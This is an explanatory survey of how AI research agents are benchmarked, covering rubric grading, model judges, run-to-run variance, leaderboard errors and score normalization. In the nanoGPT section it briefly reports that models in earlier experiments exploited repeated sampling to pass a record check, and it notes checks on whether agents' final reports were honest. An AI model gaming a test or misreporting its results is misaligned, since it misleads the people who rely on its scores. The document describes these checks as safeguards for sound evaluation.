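An attempt to replicate a paper can get some results right and others wrong. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) therefore grades replications of 20 machine-learning papers with rubrics that contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications, but not the rubric. It must write all the code itself, including a script that runs the experiments.

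The grader copies the agent's code to a fresh machine and runs the script there, so the agent gets no credit for numbers it merely wrote into a results file. The rubric has three types of items. Code items cover whether the program appears to implement some part of the method correctly, execution items cover whether that part ran, and result items cover whether the output supports the paper's finding. An agent can pass code items without a working script, so a broken submission does not automatically score zero.

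Each rubric is a tree in which every branch has a weight for its importance, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the branches or items below it. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. In the main experiment, the agent passes a code item and an execution item with weight 1 each but fails a result item with weight 2, so it earns half the credit. It passes everything in the minor experiment. Its total is

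(3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625.

The run scores 62.5% without reproducing the paper's main result. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress, but it makes the score easy to misread as the share of findings the agent confirmed.

The best agent in the original experiments, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while doctoral-level researchers scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts. These models are now old. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours allowed, so many of them probably attempted little of the full experiments.

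Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBenchX*, extend this approach to 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. Agents have to use each field's own simulation software. The grader deletes the agent's existing results, runs its code again without internet access and scores only the new output. The task score is

*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score on item *i*, between 0 and 1, and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. There are 3,168 items. A reproduction counts as full if *R* is above 0.9, so it can still miss a few of them.

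GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers. Seventy-one of the papers were not fully reproduced by any agent. Agents averaged about 62% on items about building and running the simulations, and 43% on items about whether the results supported the paper's claim. On a smartphone antenna task, Astra scored 43.5% even though its design missed the paper's central target, because it earned credit for running real simulations and reproducing several secondary measurements.

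The treatment of refusals also affects these scores. When Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 refused a task, the system passed it to Opus 5 and used that model's result. This happened on 13 tasks for Fable 5 and 11 for Fable 5.1. The Fable averages therefore show what a user of the combined system would get, but not exactly what either Fable model achieved alone. FrontierCS 2 would have counted the same refusals as failures.

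### How well model judges agree with experts

In PaperBench, experts took tens of hours to grade one submission against the rubric by hand, so Starace and colleagues built a judge from a language model. The judge grades each item separately, using the paper, the full rubric and the ten files it ranks as most relevant. With o3-mini, it costs about $66 per submission.

Starace and colleagues tested the judge on submissions that experts had already graded. Its F1 score was 0.83 with o3-mini and 0.84 with o1, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random answers. They consider the judge a reasonable substitute for a human one. That seems fair for comparing agents, although o1's accuracy was 84%, so it disagreed with the experts on roughly one item in six. Two experts might also differ on some of those items.

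Errors of this size can change the scale of the results even if they do not favour any agent. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 16% of failed items and wrongly fails 16% of passed ones. An agent that truly passes a share *p* of the items will then get

measured score = 0.84*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*).

An agent that deserves 10% gets 22.8%, and one that deserves 40% gets 43.2%. The judge ranks them correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 30 points to about 20. A better judge would report a wider gap for the same agents, so rubric scores from different judges are hard to compare.

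PaperBenchX relies less on its model judge. Ordinary code checks properties such as units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the items that need scientific interpretation. During development, Wu and colleagues tested the grading on successful, partly successful and invalid attempts, and two independent experts reviewed each task. These tests and reviews can uncover badly written items and obvious judging errors. But the paper reports no overall rate of agreement between the judge and experts, so the judge's accuracy can't be compared with that of PaperBench's judge.

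The judge is also one of the ten models tested, and came fourth with an average of 55.1%. It may give higher scores to reasoning or code that resembles its own. Grading the same submissions with a model from another company would show whether this affected the ranking.

### What code, rubrics and experts can measure

Experts can assess qualities that are hard to write into a formula or rubric. In MLS-Bench, expert reviewers found that GPT-5.4 proposed the most structurally different ideas but tended to overstate their novelty, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the cleanest implementations. On a task about how a learned simulator represents its surroundings, they judged two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's ideas reasonably novel, although the scores showed only that neither consistently beat the existing methods.

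Lyu and colleagues also tried to measure one part of this with code. For each submission, they calculated its textual similarity *s*ᵢ to each baseline *i*, and then averaged the baselines' scores βᵢ, giving more weight to the most similar:

*q* = Σ *s*ᵢβᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ.

Submissions with a higher *q*, which resembled the stronger baselines, tended to score higher. Within individual models, this trend was statistically significant for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, the three with the lowest overall averages. That supports the experts' impression that weaker models often stay close to what they were shown. But the formula doesn't measure whether an idea is new, since an agent could rewrite a familiar method in unfamiliar code.

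| Grader | What it measures well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Accuracy, speed, memory use and anything else with an exact test | Ignores whatever the formula leaves out, and errors in the grading software affect every score |
| Rubric | Partial progress through a long task with many requirements | Depends on the choice of items, their weights and the judge |
| Expert | Originality, the reasoning behind a method and unexpected side effects | Slow, expensive and hard to turn into consistent numbers |

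Similar percentages from these graders can measure different things. Claude Opus 5.5's 58% on FrontierCS 2 is the share of tasks on which it met every requirement. GPT-6 Astra's 59% on PaperBenchX is an average score that includes partial credit, and its share of full reproductions is 14%. The 14% is still not directly comparable with the 58%, because the tasks differ and PaperBenchX counts a reproduction as full if it earns at least 90% of the credit.

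Two rubric scores can be just as hard to compare. The best PaperBench result was 21% in 2025, and the best PaperBenchX result was 59% in 2026. Agents improved in between, but the benchmarks use different papers, rubric items and judges, so the 38-point difference doesn't measure that improvement.

Changing which items count can change an agent's score even when the papers stay the same. A cheaper version of PaperBench grades only the code items and does not run the experiments. o1 scored 43.4% on that version, but the relationship Starace and colleagues found between the two versions would predict only about 25% on the full benchmark. The correlation was weak, at 0.48, so a good score on the code items does not reliably show that the experiments will work.

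## Whether a result can be repeated

Even when a grader scores a run correctly, the same agent may get a very different score on its next attempt. The difference can come from the models the agent trains, its choices, the software and hardware, or an error in the evaluation system.

| Source of variation | What differs between two runs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training noise | The seed, which sets such things as a model's starting values | Fixed seeds, and an average over several of them |
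| The agent | The ideas it tries and the code it writes | Repeated runs of the agent |
| Software and hardware | Library versions, harness versions, chips and memory limits | Pinned software, and a record of the hardware |
| Evaluation errors | Whether the system grades, logs and prices the run correctly | Published checks that let outsiders spot a fault |

Remedies for unrepeatable results can't replace one another. For example, fixing the random seed makes two training jobs with the same code almost identical, but it doesn't help if the agent writes different code the second time.

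### How much agents vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the agent's share of the variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and sampling setting, and ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the combinations. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero didn't remove the variation, because the servers that run the models still introduce tiny numerical differences. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

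The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the variation and on the size of the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

*n* = 15.7σ² / *d*²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5 points, that is nine runs for a two-point difference and 36 for a one-point difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which runs each pairing it compares 52 times on a single task, cites the same two figures from the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues.

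Nine runs of 500 tasks are 4,500 attempts. With only 20 pass-or-fail tasks whose outcomes varied as much, each agent would need about 225 runs for the same precision. Research benchmarks rarely come close to that many. Lupidi and colleagues made at least ten runs per task in AIRS-Bench, and three runs are common elsewhere, so these suites can detect only large differences between agents.

Results on research tasks can also vary much more between runs. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the best published models on 20 scientific benchmarks, and ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on each of six benchmarks. On a genomics benchmark, its four improvements were between 5.8% and 6.4%. On PFDelta, a benchmark on power flow in electricity grids, they were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%. In the two better runs, the agent found an unusual way to rewrite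 the training objective, which it missed in the other two.

The main results use the 64.4% run. With the 29.4% run instead, Opus's average over the 20 benchmarks would fall from 10.4% to about 8.7%, below Claude Sonnet 4.6's 9.6%. Chance variation in a single run on one benchmark could therefore change which model leads. Zhong and colleagues decline to treat their averages as a ranking because of this kind of variation.

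Repeated runs also leave some uncertainty untouched. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific tasks with five runs each, estimates the variance of an agent's average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, as

variance = (100² / 65²) × Σ *v*ᵢ / 5,

where *v*ᵢ is the variance between the five runs on task *i*. If the standard deviation were 0.2 on every task, the average would have a standard error of 1.1 points. This answers whether the same agent would get the same average on the same 65 tasks. To find out how much the choice of tasks matters, DeltaScience draws 5,000 new sets of 65 from its own tasks, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the scores. If the agent's task averages had a standard deviation of 0.3, the choice of tasks would add an uncertainty of about 3.7 points, which no number of further runs on the same tasks could reduce.

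### Changes in software and hardware

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, differed by six percentage points between the most and least generous computing setups. A lead of that size could therefore come from more memory or processing power. For version 4.0, the developers of Terminal-Bench followed Anthropic's method by running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then choosing limits that didn't affect the scores.

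ResearchGym runs each task in a container that holds the required libraries in fixed versions. This keeps the task's software the same, but the harness can still change. ARE-bench fixed the harness version for 655 of its runs, but the version varied across the other 920, so a difference between two models in those runs could be partly due to a harness update. ARE-bench does disclose this, and it publishes a versioned list of runs that prevents a later evaluation from changing which tasks count without notice.

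### The nanoGPT study

Training noise and agent variation both affect the results of *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a study that the AI company Prime Intellect published in August 2026. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. Contestants do this by improving the optimizer and related settings. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps.

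Each agent had eight H200 chips and no internet access. A rulebook set out what the agent could edit, what counted as a record and how to use the machine. A short message told it to follow the rulebook, never stop or ask for input, and keep beating its best result. Some runs lasted more than a week.

To claim a record, an agent had to run a command that trained its model eight times on seeds it couldn't change. A locked script accepted the record only if the average loss was below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the contest's target of 3.28. If the rule had required only an average below 3.28, a method whose true average loss is exactly 3.28 would pass half the time by luck. The stricter threshold cuts that chance to about one in a thousand.

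Averaging eight training runs divides the noise by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.0013, the average has one of 0.00046. The margin of 0.00141 is about three times as large, and chance produces a deviation that big in one direction roughly once in a thousand attempts. The 0.0013 figure is realistic, since *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a report on a related contest that measures training time, reports standard deviations of 0.00145 and 0.00093 for two sets of ten runs.

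The fixed seeds prevent an agent from retraining the same model until it gets eight lucky results. Prime Intellect introduced such rules because models in earlier experiments had exploited the number of samples to pass the test. But the one-in-a-thousand chance of a false record applies to each claim separately, so an agent that tried 100 different methods, all with a true average of exactly 3.28, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false record.

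The threshold also changes the gap against which agents are measured. The contest had accepted the starting method at 3,250 steps, but the method needed 40 more to pass Prime Intellect's test. The human claim of 2,600 steps also comes from the contest. If that method needed 40 more steps too, the best agent would have closed 87% of the gap instead of 82%.

The better agents stood out partly because they handled noise well. The chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable, so the loss can change even when the same code runs on the same seed. The rulebook deliberately omitted this, but agents discovered it in 42 runs. This variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so agents could detect smaller improvements with the same compute by comparing two methods on one seed. Stronger models usually tested borderline ideas on three seeds, while weaker ones often dropped an idea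 after one bad result. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, so the study mainly measures skill at finding, testing and combining known ideas.

### Continuing only the best run

For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. The table shows some of the results, and fewer steps are better.

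| Model | Record after 24 hours | Final record | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 days |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 days |
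| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model with the same harness were typically 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable's lead over Opus 5 at that point was 35 steps, so another set of runs could easily have reversed it. By the end the lead was 194 steps, but Fable had run three times as long. Prime Intellect's comparison at equal budgets still puts these two models ahead of the rest.

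The benefit of picking the best run grows with the number of runs, as it does with best-of-k scoring. If results follow a bell curve and two runs differ by 54 steps on average, the best of three will be about 41 steps better than the average run, and the best of eight about 68. The study has an average of 8.5 runs per model, although some runs tested other harnesses or settings. A model with eight runs would beat an equally good one with three by almost 30 steps.

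The decision about which runs to continue also affects how the models rank. Sonnet 5 was 60 steps ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished 87 steps behind, having run for one day less. GPT-5.5 stopped after little more than a day, so its final record doesn't show what it could have done in a week. Models that start slowly are particularly disadvantaged, because a run that would have improved on the third day may end before then.

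The final records show each model's best run, and runs that looked promising were given more time. Prime Intellect argues that the results still separate the models into groups. This is convincing for models whose records are far apart, such as Fable and GPT-5.5, which differed by 224 steps after 24 hours, but not for models with similar records. Kimi K3's records with two harnesses differed by 44 steps, which is too little to show that either harness is better.

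Compute is the main obstacle to a cleaner comparison. Fable's long run alone took about 1,700 chip-hours. Reporting the average or median of all runs after 24 hours, with the continued runs as a separate result, would take less compute and still improve the comparison.

### ResearchGym's best and typical runs

*ResearchGym* reports both kinds of result. An agent built on GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. The scores below are shares of the published method's score, so 1 means that the agent matched it.

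| Task | Average of three runs | Best of three |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Tokenization for materials science | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.76 |

The best runs score almost twice as high as the typical ones. On the tokenization task, one of the three runs produced a result on the main sub-task, so the average score is a third of the best. Across all five tasks, 12 of the 15 runs did. The agent completed only 26.5% of all sub-tasks on average.

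Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline, by 11.5%. That run, on the time-series task, also beat the published method, but only on one of the task's two measures (0.589 to 0.463). On the other measure it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. It counts as a success because ResearchGym averages the two measures. There would have been no successes if a run had to beat the baseline on both measures, and at least two if one measure were enough, because a run on the image-and-text task narrowly beat the baseline on one of its measures.

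Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, who built ResearchGym, also gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10. Unlike in the nanoGPT study, the extra time did not improve the results, and the agent spent much of it on retries.

*AIRA_2* (2026) compares a new agent with older ones on AIRS-Bench, and on the WinoGrande task two of the agents rank differently by best score than by average. Over four runs, the new agent had an average accuracy of 0.909 and a best of 0.913. An older agent with GPT-5 had a slightly higher best, 0.915, but an average of only 0.694. The older agent also had ten runs, which gave it more chances at a high score. Most users would prefer the new agent despite its lower best score.

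With only three runs, even the average can be close to meaningless. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published findings, Claude Code averages 66.7 on one task, with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly these numbers.

### What one success in 15 shows

ResearchGym's single success in 15 runs is a rate of 6.7%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.17% to 32%. An agent with a true rate of 32% would get no more than one success in 15 runs about 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a rate of 0.17% would get at least one equally often.

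Suppose one agent succeeds in one of 15 runs (6.7%) and another succeeds in four of 15 (27%). The second agent's rate is four times as high, but if the two agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a third of the time. The second agent would need seven successes for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the first agent instead succeeded in ten of 150 runs, its rate would still be 6.7%, but the 95% confidence interval would narrow to roughly 3% to 12%.

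These calculations treat the 15 runs as equally likely to succeed, which they probably weren't. The agent may have had almost no chance on four tasks and a fair chance on the fifth. On that task it succeeded in one of three runs, and the interval for its success rate extends from about 1% to 91%. The result is good evidence that the agent can occasionally beat a strong baseline and that it usually doesn't, but very weak evidence about how often it would do so on new tasks.

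### Errors that look like ordinary scores

Repeating a run doesn't help if the evaluation system makes the same mistake every time. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined two public leaderboards for general agent benchmarks, using only their published records. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which had tested nine models with two scaffolds on an airline customer-service benchmark. On tasks that involve the airline's database, a general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points below one written for the benchmark.

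The benchmark grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and left the conversation without formally ending it, so the benchmark graded only 51% of that scaffold's attempts, compared with 98% for the other scaffold. HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded them under the benchmark's own rule, the general scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap between the two scaffolds disappeared.

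Most of the gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. An agent passes these if it leaves the database unchanged, so it could pass some of them without doing much. On tasks that require a change to the database, accuracy rose less, from 0.28 to 0.33. The correction clearly shows that HAL hadn't treated the two scaffolds equally, but it doesn't show that they are equally capable.

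HAL also counted some costs twice. Its software logged each affected model call in two layers and added both to the total. This doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs and left it correct in 46, so it changed which agents looked cheap. The leaderboard listed one run at $149.98 when it actually cost $74.99. A third error put the grader's actions in the records of what agents had done. This affected 68% of the 2,334 airline records, including 58 in which the agent had taken no action.

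The other leaderboard, τ²-bench, lets users apply new grading code to saved runs so that old and new results stay comparable. Liu found that this regrading can change the ranking. A correct and announced fix to the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed scores by −7 to +2.5 points. On the telecom tasks, the software misread four files and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but no error message stopped the process.

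Liu proposes publishing a few extra facts beside each score.

| Error | Published check |
|---|---|
| Ungraded episodes count as failures | Share of episodes that reached the grader |
| Some costs count twice | Ratio of all logged usage to usage with each call counted once |
| The grader's actions appear in the agent's record | A label showing who took each action |
| New grading code changes old scores | The grader's version, with scores before and after |

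HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but the original figures were still there in early November 2026. The customer-service results don't show how common such errors are in tests of AI research, but the same errors are possible there because a research agent can also stop in a way the harness doesn't expect. AIRS-Bench's rule of giving zero for a missing submission is reasonable if the agent failed to submit, but not if the grader failed to run. Publishing a separate count for each kind of failure would let readers tell them apart.

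### Checking individual passes

An average can be roughly right even if many of the passes behind it would not hold up if checked again. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, using two more general agent benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and Terminal-Bench. For each recorded pass, they re-graded the saved output, without rerunning the agent, to see whether it would pass again. They also asked whether the agent had really worked out its answer, whether its final report was honest, and whether five runs of the task would all give the same category of result.

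When Sediqin and colleagues re-graded recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam, between two and nine per model failed. Five gradings of the same output always agreed, but when the agents ran the tasks five times, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the model, moved between pass, partial credit and failure. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes met all four checks, compared with 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench, where instability was the most common reason for failure.

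These shares don't measure how many passes were genuine. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task would still fail at least one of five runs 41% of the time, and the study would count the pass as unstable. The check is useful for someone who needs the agent to succeed every time, but less useful for judging whether the agent can do the task at all.

The repeats also show that a single recorded pass tends to overstate an agent's ability. When a recorded pass was unstable, the agent's average over the repeats was lower than the recorded score. For recorded failures the average was higher, as one would expect if luck contributed to both. Over many tasks the two effects nearly cancelled out, so a suite average from one run per task can be fairly accurate even when the list of tasks an agent "can do" is not.

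Five repeats weren't enough to determine how stable an agent is, either. In one set of repeats, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25.3% of 87 tasks. In another set, which used 50 of those tasks, it was unstable on 46.0%. Sediqin and colleagues treat the measured rate as an estimate with sampling error. The difference seems large for chance alone, so something in the model's servers or the test setup may also have changed between the two sets.

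### Versions, subsets and trend lines

A trend line compares results from different dates, so it needs a test that stays the same. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 model cards, the documents that laboratories publish with new models, for the flagship models of seven laboratories. Only about a third of the agentic results in a card were comparable with those for the same laboratory's previous flagship, meaning that both used the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness.

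A new version of a benchmark can raise scores without any improvement in the agents. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released the corrected tasks as version 2.1. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order stayed almost the same, so either version would be suitable for ranking them. But if a trend line uses version 2.0 for last year's model and 2.1 for this year's, up to 12 points of the apparent progress could come from the repairs.

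Other changes lower scores. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the latest version removed eight of the previous 74 tasks and revised 20. The developers removed tasks that had become too easy to show differences between agents. If an agent had solved all eight removed tasks and half of the other 66, its score would drop from 55% to 50%, even if the revisions made no difference.

The choice of subset can change a score even more. If a model solves 80% of the easier half of a benchmark and 40% of the harder half, it scores 60% overall. If a laboratory reported that score alongside 80% for a successor tested only on the easier half, it would seem to have made great progress, even though the two models could be equally good. A machine-readable specification, such as Croissant Tasks, could make the version and subset easy to check.

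The most reliable way to link scores from two versions of a benchmark is to rerun the old agents on the new version, but this is expensive and sometimes impossible. Dong and colleagues tested a cheaper method on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests. They treated the easier half of the contests as the old version and the harder half as the new one, and ran only three reference agents on both. This linked the two scales almost as accurately as rerunning every old agent, with a loss of one to three points.

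The nanoGPT contest shows how a trend can mislead without such a link. In May 2026, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported a record of 2,930 steps by Claude Opus 4.7. In the August study, the newer Opus 4.8 got down only to 3,018. But in May the agents could read the contest's public submissions and build on earlier sessions, and the researchers intervened about 100 times. In August the agents worked offline and alone. Running Opus 4.7 under the August rules would show whether the newer model is worse at this task.

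## Putting scores from different tasks on one scale

Suppose an agent labels 90% of sentence pairs correctly, forecasts demand for shared rides with an average error of 1.15, cuts a program's running time from 100 seconds to 40, and trains a language model to a loss of 3.28. These results have no common unit, and a higher number is better only for the first. Their average would also depend on the units chosen, because the running time is 1,000 times as large in milliseconds as in seconds. Even two accuracies may not be comparable, since 50% is about what guessing achieves with two possible answers but would be impressive with 1,000.

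A benchmark has to convert raw scores to normalized scores before it averages them. The conversion needs fixed reference points, called anchors, such as the score of a starting solution or a strong human result. It also needs a rule for scoring results between and beyond the anchors. The choice of anchors and the choice of rule can each affect which of two agents has the higher average.

### Medals

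In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues replace each submission's raw score with where it would have placed among the people on the Kaggle contest's final leaderboard. They then award medals by Kaggle's rules, which depend on the number of teams.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
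| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

In a contest with 2,000 teams, the first 14 places earn gold, the next 86 silver and the next 100 bronze. Chan and colleagues intend a given medal to reflect a similar achievement in every contest. But an agent that beats 70% of the teams earns bronze in a contest with 250 teams and no medal in one with 1,000. This difference is fair if large contests attract a bigger share of casual entrants, which is plausible but hard to check.

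MLE-bench's main score is the share of attempts that earn any medal, so a gold counts no more than a bronze. The model o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%, for a score of 16.9%. In another 12.5% it beat the median human entry without earning a medal, and those attempts count the same as submitting nothing.

### A straight line between two solutions

METR's RE-Bench normalizes scores linearly, with the starting solution at 0 and the reference solution at 1, so the scores preserve the size of an improvement.

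Suppose the starting program takes 100 seconds and the reference program takes 20. An agent that gets the time down to 40 seconds scores (40 − 100) / (20 − 100), or 0.75. A grader could just as well measure runs per hour, and the same agent would then score (90 − 36) / (180 − 36), or 0.375.

| Running time | Score based on seconds per run | Score based on runs per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds (start) | 0 | 0 |
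| 40 seconds | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 20 seconds (reference) | 1 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 1.13 | 2.25 |

Linear scaling can also let a few tasks dominate the average. Scores on one ALE-Bench programming contest span four orders of magnitude. Dong and colleagues found that when they scaled ALE-Bench scores linearly, the top 5% of tasks supplied 79% of the total.

### The distance to a perfect score

For AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues first convert each raw score *s* to

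φ(*s*) = −log₁₀ |*s* − perfect score|,

and then place the result between two anchors:

normalized score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(reference) − φ(worst)).

The reference is the best published result, and "worst" is the lowest score from any valid run by any agent. On SVAMP, the set of arithmetic word problems, the reference is 0.942 and a perfect score is 1. Suppose the worst run scored 0.50 and an agent scores 0.90. The distances to a perfect score are 0.50 for the worst run, 0.10 for the agent and 0.058 for the reference, so φ is 0.301, 1.000 and 1.237. The agent's normalized score is

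(1.000 − 0.301) / (1.237 − 0.301) = 0.75.

A straight line between the same anchors would give (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.942 − 0.50), or about 0.90.

Lupidi and colleagues use the logarithm so that an improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.999, because each removes 90% of the remaining errors. They call this the "march of 9s", after AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase for the growing effort needed to make a system more reliable.

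### Two curves through human baselines

MLS-Bench takes both anchors from human methods that Lyu and colleagues reproduced in the task's code. The worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, which leaves the upper half of the scale for better methods. The curve that converts raw results to scores depends on whether the metric has a best possible value.

Accuracy does, so the score for an accuracy *x* is

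((*x* − worst) / (limit − worst))^γ, where γ = log 0.5 / log((best − worst) / (limit − worst)).

The exponent γ is set so that the best baseline scores 0.5. If the baselines range from 0.70 to 0.90 and the limit is 1, γ is about 1.71. An agent at 0.80, halfway between the worst and best baselines, then scores 0.15, and one at 0.95 scores 0.73.

Some metrics have no upper limit, such as the reward in certain control problems. For these the score is

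2σ((*x* − worst) / λ) − 1, where λ = (best − worst) / ln 3 and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

If *u* is the agent's lead over the worst baseline divided by the best baseline's lead over the worst, the score simplifies to (3^*u* − 1) / (3^*u* + 1). An agent that matches the best baseline has *u* = 1 and scores 0.5. An agent with twice that lead scores 0.8, and one with three times that lead scores 0.93.

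The best human baselines average 42.6 on MLS-Bench's published scale of 0 to 100, so a score of 50 does not mean human level. A task can have several metrics and settings, and different baselines may do best on different ones, so often no single method scores 50 on the whole task. In robotics, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 45.6, below 50 but above the best human baselines' 41.7.

### The clipped log-ratio

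Dong and colleagues start from two requirements for scoring a positive quantity *J*, such as speed. The score should not depend on the unit, so it can depend only on the ratio *x* = *J* / *J*_base, where *J*_base is the baseline. And successive improvements should add up, so doubling the speed and then tripling it should earn as much as a sixfold increase in one step:

*f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*).

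The only continuous functions that meet this condition are *f*(*x*) = *k* log *x*. Choosing *k* so that the reference scores 1 gives

log(*J* / *J*_base) / log(*J*_ref / *J*_base).

Dong and colleagues then raise negative scores to 0 and lower scores above 3 to 3. A submission that fails the task's acceptance check also scores 0.

In the running-time example, the agent that cut the time from 100 seconds to 40 scores log 2.5 / log 5, or 0.57, whether the grader records seconds or runs per hour. At 10 seconds it would score 1.43, and at 0.8 seconds, a 125-fold speedup, it would reach the limit of 3. For quantities without a natural zero, including Kaggle metrics, Dong and colleagues recommend a linear scale with the same limits.

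The derivation is convincing for speed, but it doesn't determine which quantity to measure. In the SVAMP example, the log-ratio gives 0.75 when applied to the error rate, the same as AIRS-Bench's formula. It gives log(0.90 / 0.50) / log(0.942 / 0.50), or 0.93, when applied to accuracy. Both versions meet the two requirements, so a benchmark designer still has to decide whether to score successes or mistakes.

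### Room above the reference

An agent that beats the reference can gain a great deal on some scales and nothing on others.

| Scale | What scores 0 | Score of the reference | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | No medal | 1, for any medal | 1 |
| RE-Bench | Starting solution | 1 | Depends on the metric |
| AIRS-Bench | Worst valid run by any agent | 1 | No limit |
| MLS-Bench | Worst baseline | 0.5 | 1 |
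| Clipped log-ratio | Baseline | 1 | 3 |

The straight line has no formal cap, but it may still leave little room for higher scores. With running time in seconds, a program that took no time at all would score only 1.25 in the example above. In MLS-Bench, better results always raise the score until the metric reaches its limit, but if the metric has no limit, each further gain over the baselines adds less to the score than the one before.

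AIRS-Bench has the opposite problem. If the worst score on SVAMP is taken as 0.50, an agent that got 299 of the 300 test questions right would have a normalized score of 2.33. If it got all 300 right, its distance from a perfect score would be zero and its normalized score would be infinite. One such run would make the agent's average infinite too, so the formula needs a cap or a minimum distance.

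### Weak and outdated anchors

An MLE-bench medal compares an agent with people who used the tools available at the time of the contest. The best agent in the original experiments averaged seven gold medals, and Kaggle requires five for its Grandmaster title. Chan and colleagues caution that the agents often had newer technology than the human contestants, that some of the contests did not award medals, and that MLE-bench's data and grading differ slightly from Kaggle's. A gold medal in an old contest may therefore be easier to earn now than it was for the original entrants.

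The published results that AIRS-Bench uses as references also go out of date, and the choice of reference can change whether an agent appears to beat human researchers. On WinoGrande, an agent scored 0.88 against a 2020 reference of 0.85. If the worst run scored 0.50, the agent's normalized score would be about 1.19, but with a reference of 0.90 it would be about 0.89.

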